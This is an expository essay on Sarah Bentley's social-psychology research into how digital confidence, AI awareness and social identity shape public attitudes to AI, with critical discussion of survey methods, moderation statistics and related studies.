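# Sarah Vivienne Bentley's research on how experience and identity shape attitudes toward AI

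## Bentley's approach and the ideas behind it

Sarah Vivienne Bentley is a social psychologist in Australia who studies why some people welcome artificial intelligence while others distrust or avoid it. She looks for part of the answer in people's past experience with computers, phones and online services, whether they notice AI when they encounter it, and their position in society. Her account draws on older research into group membership, unequal access to technology and why people adopt new tools.

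Bentley managed multimedia and interactive products in Britain from 1995 to 2002, according to her profile at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and then worked as a freelance communication consultant in France. She finished a psychology degree with the Open University in 2015 and a doctorate at the University of Queensland in 2019, in what she calls the social identity tradition. After research fellowships at Queensland, she moved to CSIRO to work on responsible AI under a programme in responsible innovation, which means trying to anticipate and discuss a new technology's effects on society, and acting on the answers, while people are still developing it. According to the University of Queensland's *Dr Sarah Bentley* page, she has since returned there to join the School of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science.

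### Social identity

A social identity is the part of a person's sense of self that comes from belonging to groups. Everyone has several, and which one is active depends a lot on the situation. Bentley (2025), in *The Application of a Social Identity Approach*, an essay on social sustainability, gives the example of a lawyer who carries her daughter into kindergarten in running shoes and half an hour later walks into her firm in heels and a suit jacket. According to Bentley, the woman perceives, thinks and feels differently as a mother than as a lawyer. The switch depends on each identity's accessibility, meaning how readily it comes to mind in a given setting, and its fit, meaning how well it suits that setting.

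Bentley doesn't take the example this far, but suppose an interviewer asked the woman for her opinion of AI at the door of the firm and again at the door of the kindergarten. At the firm she might think of software that drafts contracts, and at the kindergarten of a toy that talks to her child, so she could honestly give two different answers. If the approach is right, an attitude toward AI is less like a fixed trait than it appears in a questionnaire.

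The social identity approach grew out of experiments that Henri Tajfel, one of its founders, ran in the early 1970s. He assigned people to groups at random but told them the groups were based on something trivial, such as their guesses at the number of dots on a page. He then had them hand out points to members of their own group and the other one. They favoured their own group, although it had no history, its members never interacted, and nobody stood to gain personally.

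A researcher who knows a person's age and gender doesn't necessarily know two of that person's social identities. Participants in Tajfel's laboratory had only one label to go by, whereas the lawyer has a dozen others. *Being one of us* (León, 2023) recounts that later theorists in the same tradition also set a stricter condition, that a category becomes a social identity only once a person has come to see it as part of who they are.

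The philosopher León distinguishes belonging to a group from knowing about, endorsing and caring about the membership. Someone can belong to a group without knowing it, as a carrier of a genetic predisposition may. Someone can also know they belong without endorsing the membership, perhaps because other people imposed it, and those who do endorse it care about it to different degrees. A woman of seventy belongs to the category "over 65", for example, but she may think of herself as one of the older generation, with shared habits and grievances, or she may think of "older people" as somebody else. Women likewise differ in how strongly they identify with their gender. *Construction at Work* (Bentley, Peters and colleagues, 2019), a study of how doctoral students come to see themselves as academics, cites evidence that women who identify strongly with their gender are especially likely to have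 female role models.

This distinction separates two explanations for attitudes to AI that are easy to confuse. Suppose a survey finds that women are warier of AI than men. The reason might be circumstances associated with being a woman, such as lower pay or jobs that offer less practice with new software. Or it might be identification, a feeling that this technology is not for people like us. Researchers cannot tell these apart if the survey records only gender. They might be able to if women also rate how strongly they identify as women, because the second explanation predicts a larger gap among strong identifiers, while the first gives no particular reason to expect one.

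Bentley describes her field as broader than identification. Her University of Queensland page lists social identities, a sense of affiliation at work or in education, and what she calls situated cognitive processes, including perception and awareness. A study of who notices AI therefore belongs to her programme even if it never measures identification, but it would not be direct evidence about social identity. Neither would a finding based only on age or income brackets.

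### The digital divide

The digital divide is the gap between people who can get, afford and use digital technology well and people who cannot. Digital exclusion means being among those who cannot. Researchers first defined the divide more simply, as the gap between people who had a computer and an internet connection and people who had neither. Under that definition, the fairly obvious remedy was to lay cables, supply devices and lower prices.

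Research on the digital divide began with who had an internet connection. But two households with the same broadband can differ enormously in what they are able to do with it, so researchers began to study skills and patterns of use, and then who benefits. According to an overview of the field by CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study science and technology, Ellen Helsper tied the benefits people draw from digital technology to lasting differences in status between social groups. For example, a job-search site is more useful to someone who already has strong qualifications and contacts. On this view, a divide could remain even if everyone in a country had a connection and training.

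Confidence links these stages. CSIRO's *Digital divide AI*, an article for general readers by the team behind Bentley's 2024 study, describes the process. People with little or no access stay unfamiliar with the technology, which wears down their confidence. They then disengage and eventually come to regard themselves as not "digitally capable". This last step matters most for Bentley's argument because people can keep that belief about themselves even after their access improves.

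A lack of confidence is also easy to mistake for a lack of interest. The British telecoms regulator Ofcom reports that many people who stay offline are simply not interested. In *Confidence at every level*, the digital inclusion charity Good Things Foundation accepts this for some of them but suggests that others say "not interested" when they mean "not confident". It is much easier to tell an interviewer that you don't need something than that you can't do it. The charity concedes that confidence is hard to measure, which is one reason it is neglected. The Australian researchers Hegarty, McCosker and Kennedy worry that fear of deepfakes and scams can drive people with little confidence further away from AI tools, and so from services they need.

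Older adults' use of technology shows why it helps to keep the stages apart. *Factors Associated With Digital Confidence and Use of Technology Among Older Queenslanders* summarizes earlier research as showing that older adults often use well-established technologies but are much slower to take up emerging ones. Neither a general refusal of technology nor a lack of access alone can explain this, because someone who is slow to try a chatbot may already read the news on a tablet.

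Bentley uses the term "digital confidence" for a person's awareness of, familiarity with and sense of competence in digital technology. Because people assess themselves, a capable person can score low and a careless one high, so the measure should not replace a test of skill.

### The technology acceptance model

The standard account in research on technology adoption is the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis proposed in 1989 and which took shape around office software. It holds that people adopt a technology when they see it as useful and easy to use. According to *Examining the association between AI-enhanced education and medical students' self-directed learning*, these two perceptions shape a person's intention to use the technology, which in turn shapes actual use. Because the model is based on perceptions, a program's ability to save an accountant three hours a week matters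 only if the accountant believes it would.

The model is popular partly because it is easy to turn into a questionnaire, but it does not explain where perceptions of usefulness and ease of use come from. Many researchers add outside factors that influence these perceptions, but the basic model does not specify which factors matter or why two people might perceive the same tool differently. It leaves out a person's income, workplace, friends and past bad experiences with technology unless researchers add them.

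A later and larger model, the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, includes some of these factors. *Adoption of AI-Enabled Tools in Social Development Organizations in India* describes its four predictors. Performance expectancy and effort expectancy correspond roughly to usefulness and ease of use. Social influence is the pressure a person feels from people whose opinions matter to them, and facilitating conditions are the support and equipment available. Social influence still differs from social identity. A nurse may use an AI tool because her manager expects it, even if the tool has nothing to do with how she sees herself.

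*Medical Practitioners' Acceptance and Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of doctors in western China, gives some idea of what the basic model can miss. It tested seven possible reasons for low uptake at a referral hospital in the capital of the country's poorest province. Only social influence predicted willingness to adopt when the researchers analysed the variables together, and none did when they tested them one at a time. I would give that result little weight without the follow-up interviews, which showed that medical staff knew surprisingly little about the technology. The researchers ultimately blamed administrators for neither acquiring the systems nor training anyone to use them.

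Davis's office workers knew which program they were judging, but AI is often built into a map, a bank's fraud check or a news feed without a label. A person who doesn't recognise it there has formed no view of its usefulness, which makes usefulness and ease of use hard to apply. Bentley calls this recognition AI awareness.

### Moderation

The chain from poor access to low confidence to disengagement is a claim about sequence. A different claim is that experience works differently on different people: that practice with AI warms a confident person to it and leaves an unconfident one cold, or colder. Statisticians call this moderation, a pattern in which the link between two things is stronger or weaker depending on a third. The usual way to write it is

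attitude = b0 + b1(experience) + b2(confidence) + b3(experience × confidence)

Here b0 is the attitude of someone who scores zero on both experience and confidence, and b3 measures the moderation. If experience rises by one unit while confidence stays fixed, the second term grows by b1 and the last by b3 times confidence, so the slope for experience is b1 + b3(confidence). If b3 is zero, everyone has the same slope. Confident people may still be more positive at every level of experience, but that difference reflects b2 and is not moderation.

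In this example with invented numbers, attitude runs from 0 to 100, experience is the number of AI tools a person has tried, from 0 to 10, and confidence runs from 0 to 4. If b0 = 40, b1 = −1, b2 = 3 and b3 = 1, the slope for experience is −1 + confidence.

| Confidence | Slope for experience | Attitude after 0 tools | Attitude after 10 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 40 | 30 |
| 1 | 0 | 43 | 43 |
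| 2 | +1 | 46 | 56 |
| 4 | +3 | 52 | 82 |

The same ten tools are associated with a score ten points lower for the least confident person and thirty points higher for the most confident. If half the people in a sample had a confidence of 0 and half a confidence of 2, with the same spread of experience in each half, the slopes of −1 and +1 would cancel. An analyst who left out the product term would then report that experience makes no difference to anyone.

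The coefficient b1 describes the effect of experience only for people whose confidence is zero, so its value of −1 in the example is easy to misread as evidence that experience makes people in general view AI less favorably. If the analyst measures confidence from its midpoint of 2 instead, b1 becomes +1, while b3 and every prediction stay the same.

The formula is symmetrical: the slope for confidence is b2 + b3(experience), so researchers must use theory to choose which variable to call the moderator. The formula also doesn't establish cause and effect. In a cross-sectional survey, which collects each person's answers only once, confident people who have used ten tools may report warmer attitudes because using the tools improved their opinion of AI, or because people who already liked AI sought out more of it.

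### The AI studies, 2024 to 2026

The University of Queensland's publication list shows the order in which Bentley took up these questions. In *The digital divide in action* (2024), she and four colleagues ask whether people's experiences with digital technology carry over into how they relate to AI. *Knowing you know nothing in the age of generative AI* (2025), which she wrote alone, is about recognising one's own ignorance. *Seeing is believing* (online 2025, journal issue 2026), written with David Evans, examines whether groups in society differ in AI awareness and whether awareness goes with particular beliefs about AI. *Socio-contextual barriers in AI adoption* (2026), written with Evans and Melanie McGrath, adds awareness to the technology acceptance model and examines how a person's social setting affects adoption. Bentley has also published surveys of what Australians think of responsible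 innovation in science and technology generally, and a 2026 study of whether feeling knowledgeable helps people in the grain industry adopt new technology.

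## Digital confidence and attitudes toward AI

In late 2023, about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Bentley and four colleagues (Naughtin, McGrath, Irons and Cooper) surveyed 303 Australian adults about digital technology and AI. They published their main findings in March 2024 in *The digital divide in action*. Women, older people and several other groups reported less digital confidence. The strength of the link between people's experience of everyday AI and their general attitude toward AI also varied with their digital confidence.

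### What the survey measured

The team created its own measure of digital confidence, which combines awareness, familiarity and a sense of competence in one score. This makes sense if the three usually go together, but they don't have to. A retired engineer may know how a smart speaker works but never have used one, while her grandson talks to one every day without knowing where his questions go. They could get the same score and count as equally confident, even though she needs practice using the speaker and he needs someone to explain how it works.

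*Attitudinal openness to AI as supervisor or colleague/subordinate in Japan* separates people's judgments of their own digital skills from their actual ability. It has one index for familiarity with advanced technologies and another for whether respondents can do spreadsheet, macro and programming tasks. Bentley's measure is closer to the familiarity index. This suits her argument, because someone who wrongly believes they are hopeless with computers may avoid them as much as someone who really does struggle with them.

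The order of the questions could also matter. According to CSIRO's public article, the team asked people to rate their confidence with digital technology before asking them about their hopes, fears and expectations of AI. Someone who has just reported low confidence may answer the AI questions more warily than they otherwise would, which would make digital confidence and attitudes toward AI look more closely related than they are.

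An overall attitude toward AI also combines views that can differ within one person. *From tools to thieves* (2025) measured trust by asking whether AI is accurate, safe and good for most people, and separately measured willingness to do things such as depend on AI's decisions or share feelings with it. A person could easily score high on trust and low on willingness. Digital confidence seems more likely to affect whether people will try a tool than whether they think AI is good for society, but a single attitude score can't show that difference.

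### Who felt less confident

Women, older people and people on lower salaries reported less digital confidence. So did people with less digital access or lower digital well-being, a loose term for how well technology fits into a person's life. Most of these findings match earlier research on digital exclusion. CSIRO's article also lists First Nations peoples and people in remote areas among the Australians most at risk of exclusion, but it doesn't list either among the groups who were less confident in the survey. The sample of 303 probably included too few people from either group to say much about them.

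The groups also overlap. BITRE's *Digital Exclusion in Australia*, a government analysis of people without home internet, reports that Australians with disability tend to be older, less likely to be employed and on lower incomes. Age and salary are also related, since many retired people have no salary. A regression can estimate their effects separately, but only if the sample includes enough older people with high salaries and younger people with low ones.

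The gender gap is harder to explain, because being a woman doesn't by itself make anyone worse with computers. *Changing Technology Use, Confidence, and Support Needs Among Older Adults* found the same gap in British retirement villages and looked for an explanation in people's working lives. Women of that generation more often left school early, took breaks to care for family and worked in lower-status jobs, so many of them missed the years when offices adopted computers. Some of the women interviewed had started using technology at work by chance, for example when a shop picked them for training on a computerised till. The researchers suggest that even such chance exposure may build lasting confidence.

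If they're right, part of the gap should shrink as women who have used computers throughout their careers grow old. Stereotypes of technology as a male domain might not fade as easily. According to *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of Italy, these stereotypes can make women identify with technology less and see it as less relevant to them. The study also notes that doing more of the housework leaves women less time to try new tools. Only the stereotype explanation involves social identity, and the existence of a gap isn't enough to support it over the others.

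### From confidence to attitudes

According to CSIRO's article, the more digitally confident people felt, the more positive they were about AI. Other researchers have found something similar with different measures. In *Digital Health Competence and Attitudes Toward AI Among Health Care Professionals*, coders sorted health workers' attitudes into categories. Workers with higher digital competence were more likely to be positive than negative, even after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Competence was not significantly linked to being ambivalent or uncertain.

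Older people may be only slightly warier of AI, even if they are less confident and less confident people are warier of it. Suppose age and confidence had a correlation of −0.3, confidence and attitude had one of 0.3, and age affected attitude only through confidence. The correlation between age and attitude would then be −0.3 × 0.3 = −0.09. That is too small to detect reliably with 303 people, where the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.11 either way.

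Some studies don't find an age gap. Attitudes among the health workers did not differ significantly by age or sex. In *Adopting AI* (2023), which analysed answers from 886 Americans, the coefficient for age was zero to three decimal places. The analysis held self-reported knowledge of AI constant, so this coefficient excludes any effect age has through knowledge. But that effect is unlikely to be large, because the coefficient for knowledge was only 0.061. Gender had a much larger coefficient, 0.365 in absolute value, though it isn't strictly comparable with the one for knowledge, which measures a step on a scale rather than the difference between men and women.

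### Which way the moderation runs

The paper's abstract reports that confidence moderates the link between experience and attitude, but not whether the link is stronger for confident or unconfident people.

The public article's summary is compatible with two quite different patterns, because confident people are more positive at every level of experience in both. In a hypothetical example with attitudes scored from 0 to 100, unconfident people might score 40 with little experience of AI and 45 with a lot, while confident people go from 60 to 80. Experience is then associated with warmer attitudes mostly among people who were already comfortable with technology, and the gap between the groups is wider among experienced users. In the other pattern, unconfident people might go from 40 to 60 and confident people only from 70 to 75, perhaps because they had less room to rise. The gap is then narrower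 among experienced users.

The difference matters for policy. If the first pattern holds and is causal, handing out AI tools would do little for unconfident people and might leave them further behind. If the second holds and is causal, getting them to use the tools could be one of the best ways to help them.

Currie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model-powered system for semi-structured interview in health research*, repeat the claim that digital confidence moderates the link between "experiences with everyday AI technologies" and overall attitudes, again without saying whether it strengthens or weakens that link. They don't test the claim. They also don't make clear whether "experiences" means how much AI people have used or how well it went. If it means how well it went, a link with general attitudes is unsurprising, and confidence changes how far people generalise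 from a good or bad encounter to AI as a whole.

A sample of 303 is also small for testing moderation. If an analyst split it into a more confident and a less confident half and compared the correlation between experience and attitude in each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.23, twice that of a single correlation in the full sample. Even correlations of 0.2 and 0.4 would be hard to tell apart. An analysis that uses the full range of confidence scores is somewhat more precise. Still, when a small study detects moderation, it tends to overestimate the size, because only the larger estimates can be distinguished from noise. Replication in a bigger sample would therefore be more useful for testing moderation than for testing the simple link between confidence and attitudes.

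### The spill-over argument

Bentley and her colleagues interpret their results as a warning that digital exclusion will also affect people's relationship with AI. To the chain from poor access to disengagement, they add a further step in which people bring the same wariness to AI. The survey covers parts of this sequence.

| Step in the argument | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| People with less access are less confident | Measured, as an association |
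| Little access leaves people unfamiliar with technology, which erodes their confidence | Inferred; familiarity is already part of the confidence score |
| Low confidence leads people to disengage | Inferred from earlier research |
| Less confident people are less positive about AI | Measured, as an association |
| Confidence alters the link between everyday AI experience and general attitudes | Measured, as moderation |
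| Exclusion now will cause wariness of AI later | Inferred |

The survey can't show that unfamiliar people become less confident, because familiarity is part of its measure of digital confidence and they score lower partly by definition. To test this, researchers would need to measure familiarity separately and see whether unfamiliar people's sense of competence later falls.

There is a little independent evidence of spill-over from ridesharing, a quite different technology. In *Adopting AI*, people who had used ridesharing before the pandemic were slightly more supportive of AI, by 0.09 to 0.11 points on the study's index, depending on which measure of AI experience the analysis included. Only one of the four estimates was statistically significant at the 5% level, and each full model explained less than 7% of the variation in support. Old habits with technology may well carry over to AI,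 but on this evidence the effect is small.

Attitudes toward AI could also affect digital confidence. In a British poll reported in Good Things Foundation's *New research reveals Britain’s AI confidence gap risks leaving millions left behind* (2025), 38% of adults said they felt less confident going online since the rise of AI tools such as ChatGPT. People don't remember their past confidence very accurately, so the exact figure deserves some caution. But if fear of AI can lower someone's confidence online, a one-time survey will find low confidence and wariness of AI together, whichever came first. A general dislike of change could also produce both.

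Confidence may also be more specific to familiar tools than the argument assumes. auDA's *Digital Lives 26* (2026) found that Australians were more confident online than ever before, and attributed that confidence largely to habitual use of the same everyday services. Someone who has paid bills through the same banking app for ten years may be at ease with it and still not know what to type into a chatbot. Bentley's finding that general confidence is associated with attitudes to AI suggests that some confidence carries over to new tools, probably more when they resemble what people already use.

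### The people the survey missed

The paper describes its participants as a diverse online community sample. The public article by Bentley and Naughtin, which also ran as SmartCompany's *Will AI help bridge the 'digital divide' or make it worse?* (2024), calls them "a representative selection" of Australian adults. A diverse sample includes many kinds of people, but it is representative only if it includes them in roughly the proportions found in the population. The paper's description is safer to rely on.

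A later Australian online survey, *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), had an almost even split of men and women but a larger share of people aged 18 to 44 than the census. The paper describes this age imbalance as common in online recruitment. Nearly half of the participants used AI outside health care at least once a day.

A study of digital exclusion with 303 participants is likely to include few or no people who are offline. About 98% of Australian adults had internet access at home in 2024, according to BITRE, so even a representative sample of that size would contain only about six people without it. That is too few to analyse, and online recruitment tends to miss even those. Covering this group better takes a much larger survey that also reaches people offline. More than 5,500 adults answered the national survey that Hegarty and colleagues use in 2024, including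 people who had never used the internet.

The larger group missing from the sample may be people who have an internet connection but would never sign up for an online survey. Leaving out the least confident people narrows the range of confidence scores, which usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is in the population. But the unconfident people who do sign up may be unusually willing to try technology, in which case their attitudes to AI would be a poor guide to everyone else's. It is impossible to tell from the sample alone which distortion is larger.

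The survey also dates from 2023, when few people used chatbots every day and "everyday AI" mostly meant systems working in the background of other products. ADM+S's *Digital divide narrows but gaps remain for Australians as GenAI use surges* reports that the national score for digital skills and confidence rose by 8.7 points between 2023 and 2025, to 73.6. Among people aged 75 and over, it rose from 23.3 to 41.5. The link between confidence and attitudes may still hold, but the 2023 levels are no longer current, and an older person's low confidence may not be permanent.

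### Building confidence

Bentley and her co-authors conclude that digital inclusion takes more than access and skills, and that governments and developers need to pay attention to how capable people feel. The Good Things Foundation makes the same case in Britain, where it wants confidence to count alongside "connectivity, kit, and capability". Bentley and Naughtin give the example of chatbots that could make medical services cheaper and easier to reach. People who are afraid to use these chatbots would not benefit from them, even with good broadband.

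This conclusion is reasonable, but the survey doesn't show that raising someone's confidence would change how they feel about AI. To test that, researchers would need to randomly offer some people support to build their confidence, then compare their attitudes with everyone else's some months later. Warmer attitudes also aren't obviously the right goal. One participant in *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* had little trust in medical AI but trusted health care providers to choose ethical systems. That is a considered position, and more confidence with computers wouldn't necessarily change it, nor should it have to. A programme might do better to help people learn to try a tool, judge it and turn it down if they want to.

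Making an AI tool easier to use may help as much as trying to build users' confidence. Currie and colleagues built an AI interviewer and tested it with fewer than thirty caregivers of children with asthma, all living in subsidised housing in Washington, DC. Early testers had trouble with reading, navigation and typing, so the team enlarged the text, raised the contrast and let people speak their answers. A researcher was there to help with technical problems. The caregivers found the system easy to use and liked its tone, although their comfort with digital technology varied. The study had no comparison group and collected ratings only after the interviews, so it can't show whether anyone became more confident. It also can't show whether the caregivers would have managed as well at home on their own.

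## Awareness of AI, perceived usefulness and acceptance

A person can be comfortable using a phone without realising that AI chooses many of the videos it shows. In *Seeing is believing*, Bentley and David Evans studied AI awareness in different social groups and its links to beliefs about AI.

### What people recognise as AI

Whether people recognize AI depends heavily on the product. *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen*, a study of how IT professionals and other people picture AI, cites a survey in which 90% of respondents knew that voice assistants use AI, but only one in three associated it with online shopping sites, video streaming and social media. A voice assistant talks back, but viewers of a streaming service can't easily tell whether an editor or an algorithm picked the films it shows.

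A single awareness score therefore depends a good deal on which technologies the researcher asks about. Suppose a survey lists ten technologies and counts how many each person identifies as using AI. If eight were as obvious as voice assistants and two as hidden as streaming recommendations, people would average 7.9 out of 10 at those recognition rates. With two obvious and eight hidden, the same people would average 4.5. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), a British survey, partly avoids this problem by asking about each use of AI separately, and it found that awareness varied greatly between uses.

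Someone could also get full marks on a list made up only of AI products by guessing that everything electronic contains AI. Including a few items without AI, such as a basic pocket calculator, would expose this.

Asking people whether they know what AI is doesn't show what they understand by the term. *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen* cites research in Poland, where 81% of people believed they knew what AI was but only 17% connected it with new smartphones. The examples they thought of most often were a humanoid robot, an advanced computer and a self-driving car.

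These figures come from before chatbots were common. According to GovAI's review of opinion research, *What does the public think about AI*, awareness has risen as large numbers of people knowingly use AI tools for the first time. In Australia, almost half of adults have used generative AI (Australian National University, *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI*, 2026). But using a chatbot doesn't necessarily help people spot the AI in a bank's fraud check, and it might even make this harder if they come to think "AI" means chatbots. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, report that 66% of people worldwide intentionally use AI regularly, while about half don't feel they understand AI or when and how organisations use it.

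### Who has heard of AI

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) is the largest study to check how awareness of AI differs between social groups. Pew asked adults in 25 countries how much they had heard or read about AI. Across those countries, a median of 34% had heard a lot, 47% a little and 14% nothing at all. Young adults, men, people with more education and people who are online almost constantly were more likely to have heard a lot, and in some cases much more likely.

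| Country | Share who had heard a lot about AI | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 77% of adults under 35 | 39% of adults aged 50 and over |
| Hungary | 49% of men | 27% of women |
| Poland | 68% of people online almost constantly | 26% of people online less often |

Pew chose these as striking examples, so they aren't typical. The gender gap is also less consistent than the others. Men were ahead in only about half of the 25 countries, whereas younger adults and more educated people were ahead in most, and constant internet users in all.

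These breakdowns take one characteristic at a time. Young people are online more, so the age gap and the internet gap may partly be the same gap. In some countries, people with less education were less likely to answer the question, which makes the education gap there harder to judge.

Pew's question also differs from Bentley's sense of AI awareness, which is about recognising AI in use. A retired teacher who reads the newspaper may have heard a lot about AI without realising that it ranks the posts on her Facebook page. Pew's results make it plausible that older and less educated people also recognise AI less often, but only a recognition task could confirm this. Because people rated themselves, some of the gender gap could come from men being readier to say that they know a lot.

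People in richer countries tend to have heard more about AI. For example, 47% of Americans had heard a lot about it, compared with 12% of Kenyans. But in a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, people in advanced economies reported less AI training and literacy than people in emerging ones. The surveys cover different sets of countries, and people may rate themselves against those around them, so the standard may vary by country. Still, treating "awareness" and "literacy" as synonyms would lead to opposite conclusions about whether rich countries are ahead, depending on the survey used.

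### Awareness and beliefs about AI

The groups that have heard less about AI also tend to worry about it more. The Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* uses the same Pew survey to show that adults aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 35 to be more concerned than excited about AI in every country. In the UK the figures were 46% and 31%, and in Greece 59% and 18%. Women also report more concern than men. YouGov similarly found that people who said they were very well informed about AI tended to have more favourable views of its effects on society.

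Greater awareness of AI does not always come with less fear of it. Americans have heard far more about AI than people in the median country, but according to IT-Online's report on the Pew survey, the United States was among the most worried countries, along with Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a repeated survey, found that the British public became more pessimistic about AI's impact on society as awareness and understanding grew.

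These findings can all be true at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of a country is aware of AI and rates it 60 out of 100, while everyone else rates it 40. The average is 44. Some years later, 60% are aware, but bad news has lowered their rating to 50 and everyone else's to 30. The average has fallen to 42, even though awareness has tripled and aware people are still 20 points more positive. A single survey would show the 20-point gap but not the fall in the average.

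Differences between groups also vary across studies. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, finds that younger people, men and more educated people are more positive about AI, whatever it is used for. In *From tools to thieves*, however, older participants trusted AI more than younger ones and were more willing to adopt it, although they thought it less competent. Older people's lower awareness can't explain both results unless it has different effects in different groups.

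Noticing AI could also strengthen or weaken a particular belief. A woman who learns that an algorithm picks the news in her feed could feel less in control because it has been choosing for her all along, or more in control because she now knows there is a setting to change. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* mentions that people with more computer and AI literacy may see more risk in AI systems because they may also be more aware of how those systems use personal data.

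### Awareness and transparency

Many proposals for trustworthy AI rely on transparency, meaning that a company tells people how its system works or why it reached a decision. But people often don't know that AI is present, and then they have no reason to look for an explanation. If people with less education and online experience are also the least likely to notice AI, better explanations will mostly reach those who already have more of both.

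The claim that people often don't notice AI is well supported, at least for systems that run in the background. If the one-in-three figure for streaming is right, about 33 of every 100 viewers would know that AI was involved. If three in ten of those opened a page explaining the recommendations, about 10 people would read it. Making that page clearer would not directly help the other 90.

Some forms of transparency work without prior awareness. Viewers can learn that AI is present from a label beside the recommended film, whereas they would need to know this already to look for a help page about it. The argument is therefore strong against explanations that people must look for, but much weaker against notices they can't help seeing. Disclosure can also protect people who never read it. If a lender has to publish how its system scores applicants, a journalist or regulator may discover that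 it treats some of them unfairly, which can help those applicants even if they don't know that AI was involved.

The claim about who misses out is less certain, because Pew's evidence concerns what people have heard about AI. To test it, researchers would need to show the same labelled and unlabelled products to people of different ages and levels of education, then check who noticed the AI and who used the explanation.

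Noticing AI doesn't guarantee a better decision either. People may say they want companies to disclose their use of AI, then think less of anything that carries the label, even if it is good. They also need some idea of what to do with the information. Nickels (2026), in *Knowing when and when not to use AI*, reports on a panel of 25 Australians aged 19 to 68 who found AI increasingly hard to avoid. They thought being able to question it, assess it and decide when to use it was more important than knowing how it works. The panel is too small to represent the country, but its priorities are sensible. For example, a patient can ask for a second opinion on a scan without understanding neural networks, but she does have to know that software read the scan.

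### Adding awareness to the acceptance model

In *Socio-contextual barriers in AI adoption*, Bentley, Evans and Melanie McGrath add awareness to the technology acceptance model, which otherwise doesn't cover AI that people haven't noticed. Awareness might make AI seem more useful, because a driver who learns that AI predicts traffic has a concrete benefit to think of. Researchers would then look for an indirect path from awareness, through perceived usefulness, to intention to use AI. If one extra point of awareness goes with 0.5 points more perceived usefulness, and one extra point of usefulness goes with 0.6 points more intention, the indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 points. Awareness could also affect intention directly, for instance by making AI feel normal. Or it could act as a moderator, so that usefulness predicts intention strongly among people who recognise AI and hardly at all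 among those who don't.

If awareness works by revealing AI's benefits, showing people good examples of AI they already use might be enough to increase acceptance. If awareness instead moderates the effect of perceived usefulness, telling people about AI would give their existing judgments of its usefulness more influence on whether they use it, and those who think it useless would become less likely to do so.

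A study of health workers suggests that awareness could contribute a lot. *Determinants of AI Adoption in Saudi Arabian Healthcare Institutions* extended the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, the model's larger successor, and found that "awareness and knowledge" was the strongest predictor of intention to use AI, with a substantially larger effect than all the other factors combined. However, that measure combined having heard of AI with understanding what it can and can't do. A radiographer who knows the limits of an image-analysis program has much more than awareness in Bentley's sense, so the result doesn't show that recognising AI alone makes people want to use it.

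The outcome in the Saudi study was also intention, which is an odd measure for AI that people don't notice. People usually decide to try a chatbot before they use it, but they can use the AI in a news feed every day without ever intending to, and so adopt it, in a way, without accepting it.

Asking people how much AI they use is also unreliable, because they can report only the AI they know about. Suppose 100 people watch the same streaming service for the same number of hours and 33 of them know it uses AI. Only those 33 would count the service when a researcher asks about their use of AI. Awareness would then appear to predict use strongly, although all 100 people used the service equally. Researchers could avoid this error by using device records or by studying only tools that people have to open deliberately, but the second approach leaves out the hidden AI that makes awareness interesting.

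### Feeling knowledgeable: the grain growers

*Knowledge is power*, a 2026 article by Bentley, Jessica Irons and Roger Lawes listed by the University of Queensland, is about the importance of "subjective knowledgeability" for supporting technology adoption in the Australian grain industry. Subjective knowledgeability is how much people feel they know, regardless of how much they actually know. The article concerns farm technology in general, so it is evidence about AI only by analogy.

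The analogy is closer in some respects than in others. A grower considering a new guidance system for a tractor already knows that it exists, what it costs and roughly what it is for. But he may hold back because he feels unable to judge it. He can't easily repeat a season, so a bad purchase could cost him a good part of a year's income, and it makes sense to wait if he doesn't trust his own judgment.

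In a Roy Morgan survey of Australian farmers, 37% gave this kind of reason, saying they didn't know enough about agricultural technology. About as many (36%) blamed poor internet and telephone connections, while fewer said they had no need for the technology (23%) or saw little benefit in it (19%). Yet 89% had used farm technology at some time. If the 37% and the 89% both refer to all the farmers surveyed, at least 26% had used such technology and still felt they didn't know enough. People who feel they know too little evidently still adopt some technology, though the feeling may matter more for their next, less familiar purchase.

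Felt knowledge can also result from adoption, since a grower who has used yield maps for five years will feel he knows about them. Even if the feeling leads to purchases, advisers shouldn't simply try to boost it, because a farmer who wrongly believes he understands a system may buy one that doesn't suit his land.

### Lower literacy, greater receptivity

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found across seven studies that people with lower AI literacy were typically more receptive to AI. They also asked 301 people online to predict the relationship, and 64% expected people who know more about AI to want to use it more, while only 17% expected the reverse. All 36 executives they questioned at a large European insurer said they would aim new AI products at customers with more AI literacy.

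Tully and colleagues define AI literacy as objective knowledge, and in most of their studies they tested it with 25 or 17 questions. In one study, undergraduates with lower scores were more willing to use AI for their assignments. In another, people with lower scores reported using AI more often over the previous six months, and literacy helped to predict this even after accounting for general knowledge and readiness to adopt technology. This is some evidence that the difference isn't limited to what people say they would do. A comparison of 27 countries found a similar pattern, but it measured a country's literacy by its AI education, skills and jobs, and countries with many AI engineers differ from others in many ways besides knowledge.

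Tully and colleagues suggest that people who know less about AI are keener to use it because it seems magical to them. They may be amazed that AI can predict how funny a joke is, because that seems to require a sense of humour, while someone who knows about pattern matching is less impressed. This amazement has to outweigh their other attitudes, since people with less AI literacy also thought AI less capable and less ethical, and feared it more.

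The best evidence for this comes from a study that varied the tasks. People with lower AI literacy were again more receptive to AI for tasks that seemed to need distinctly human qualities, but less receptive for tasks that didn't. That reversal is hard to explain if people with low scores simply like all technology. But Tully and colleagues didn't assign people to learn about AI, so their results don't prove that a course would lower anyone's interest. The research also dates from 2024 or earlier, and chatbots may seem less magical to people who have used them every working day since.

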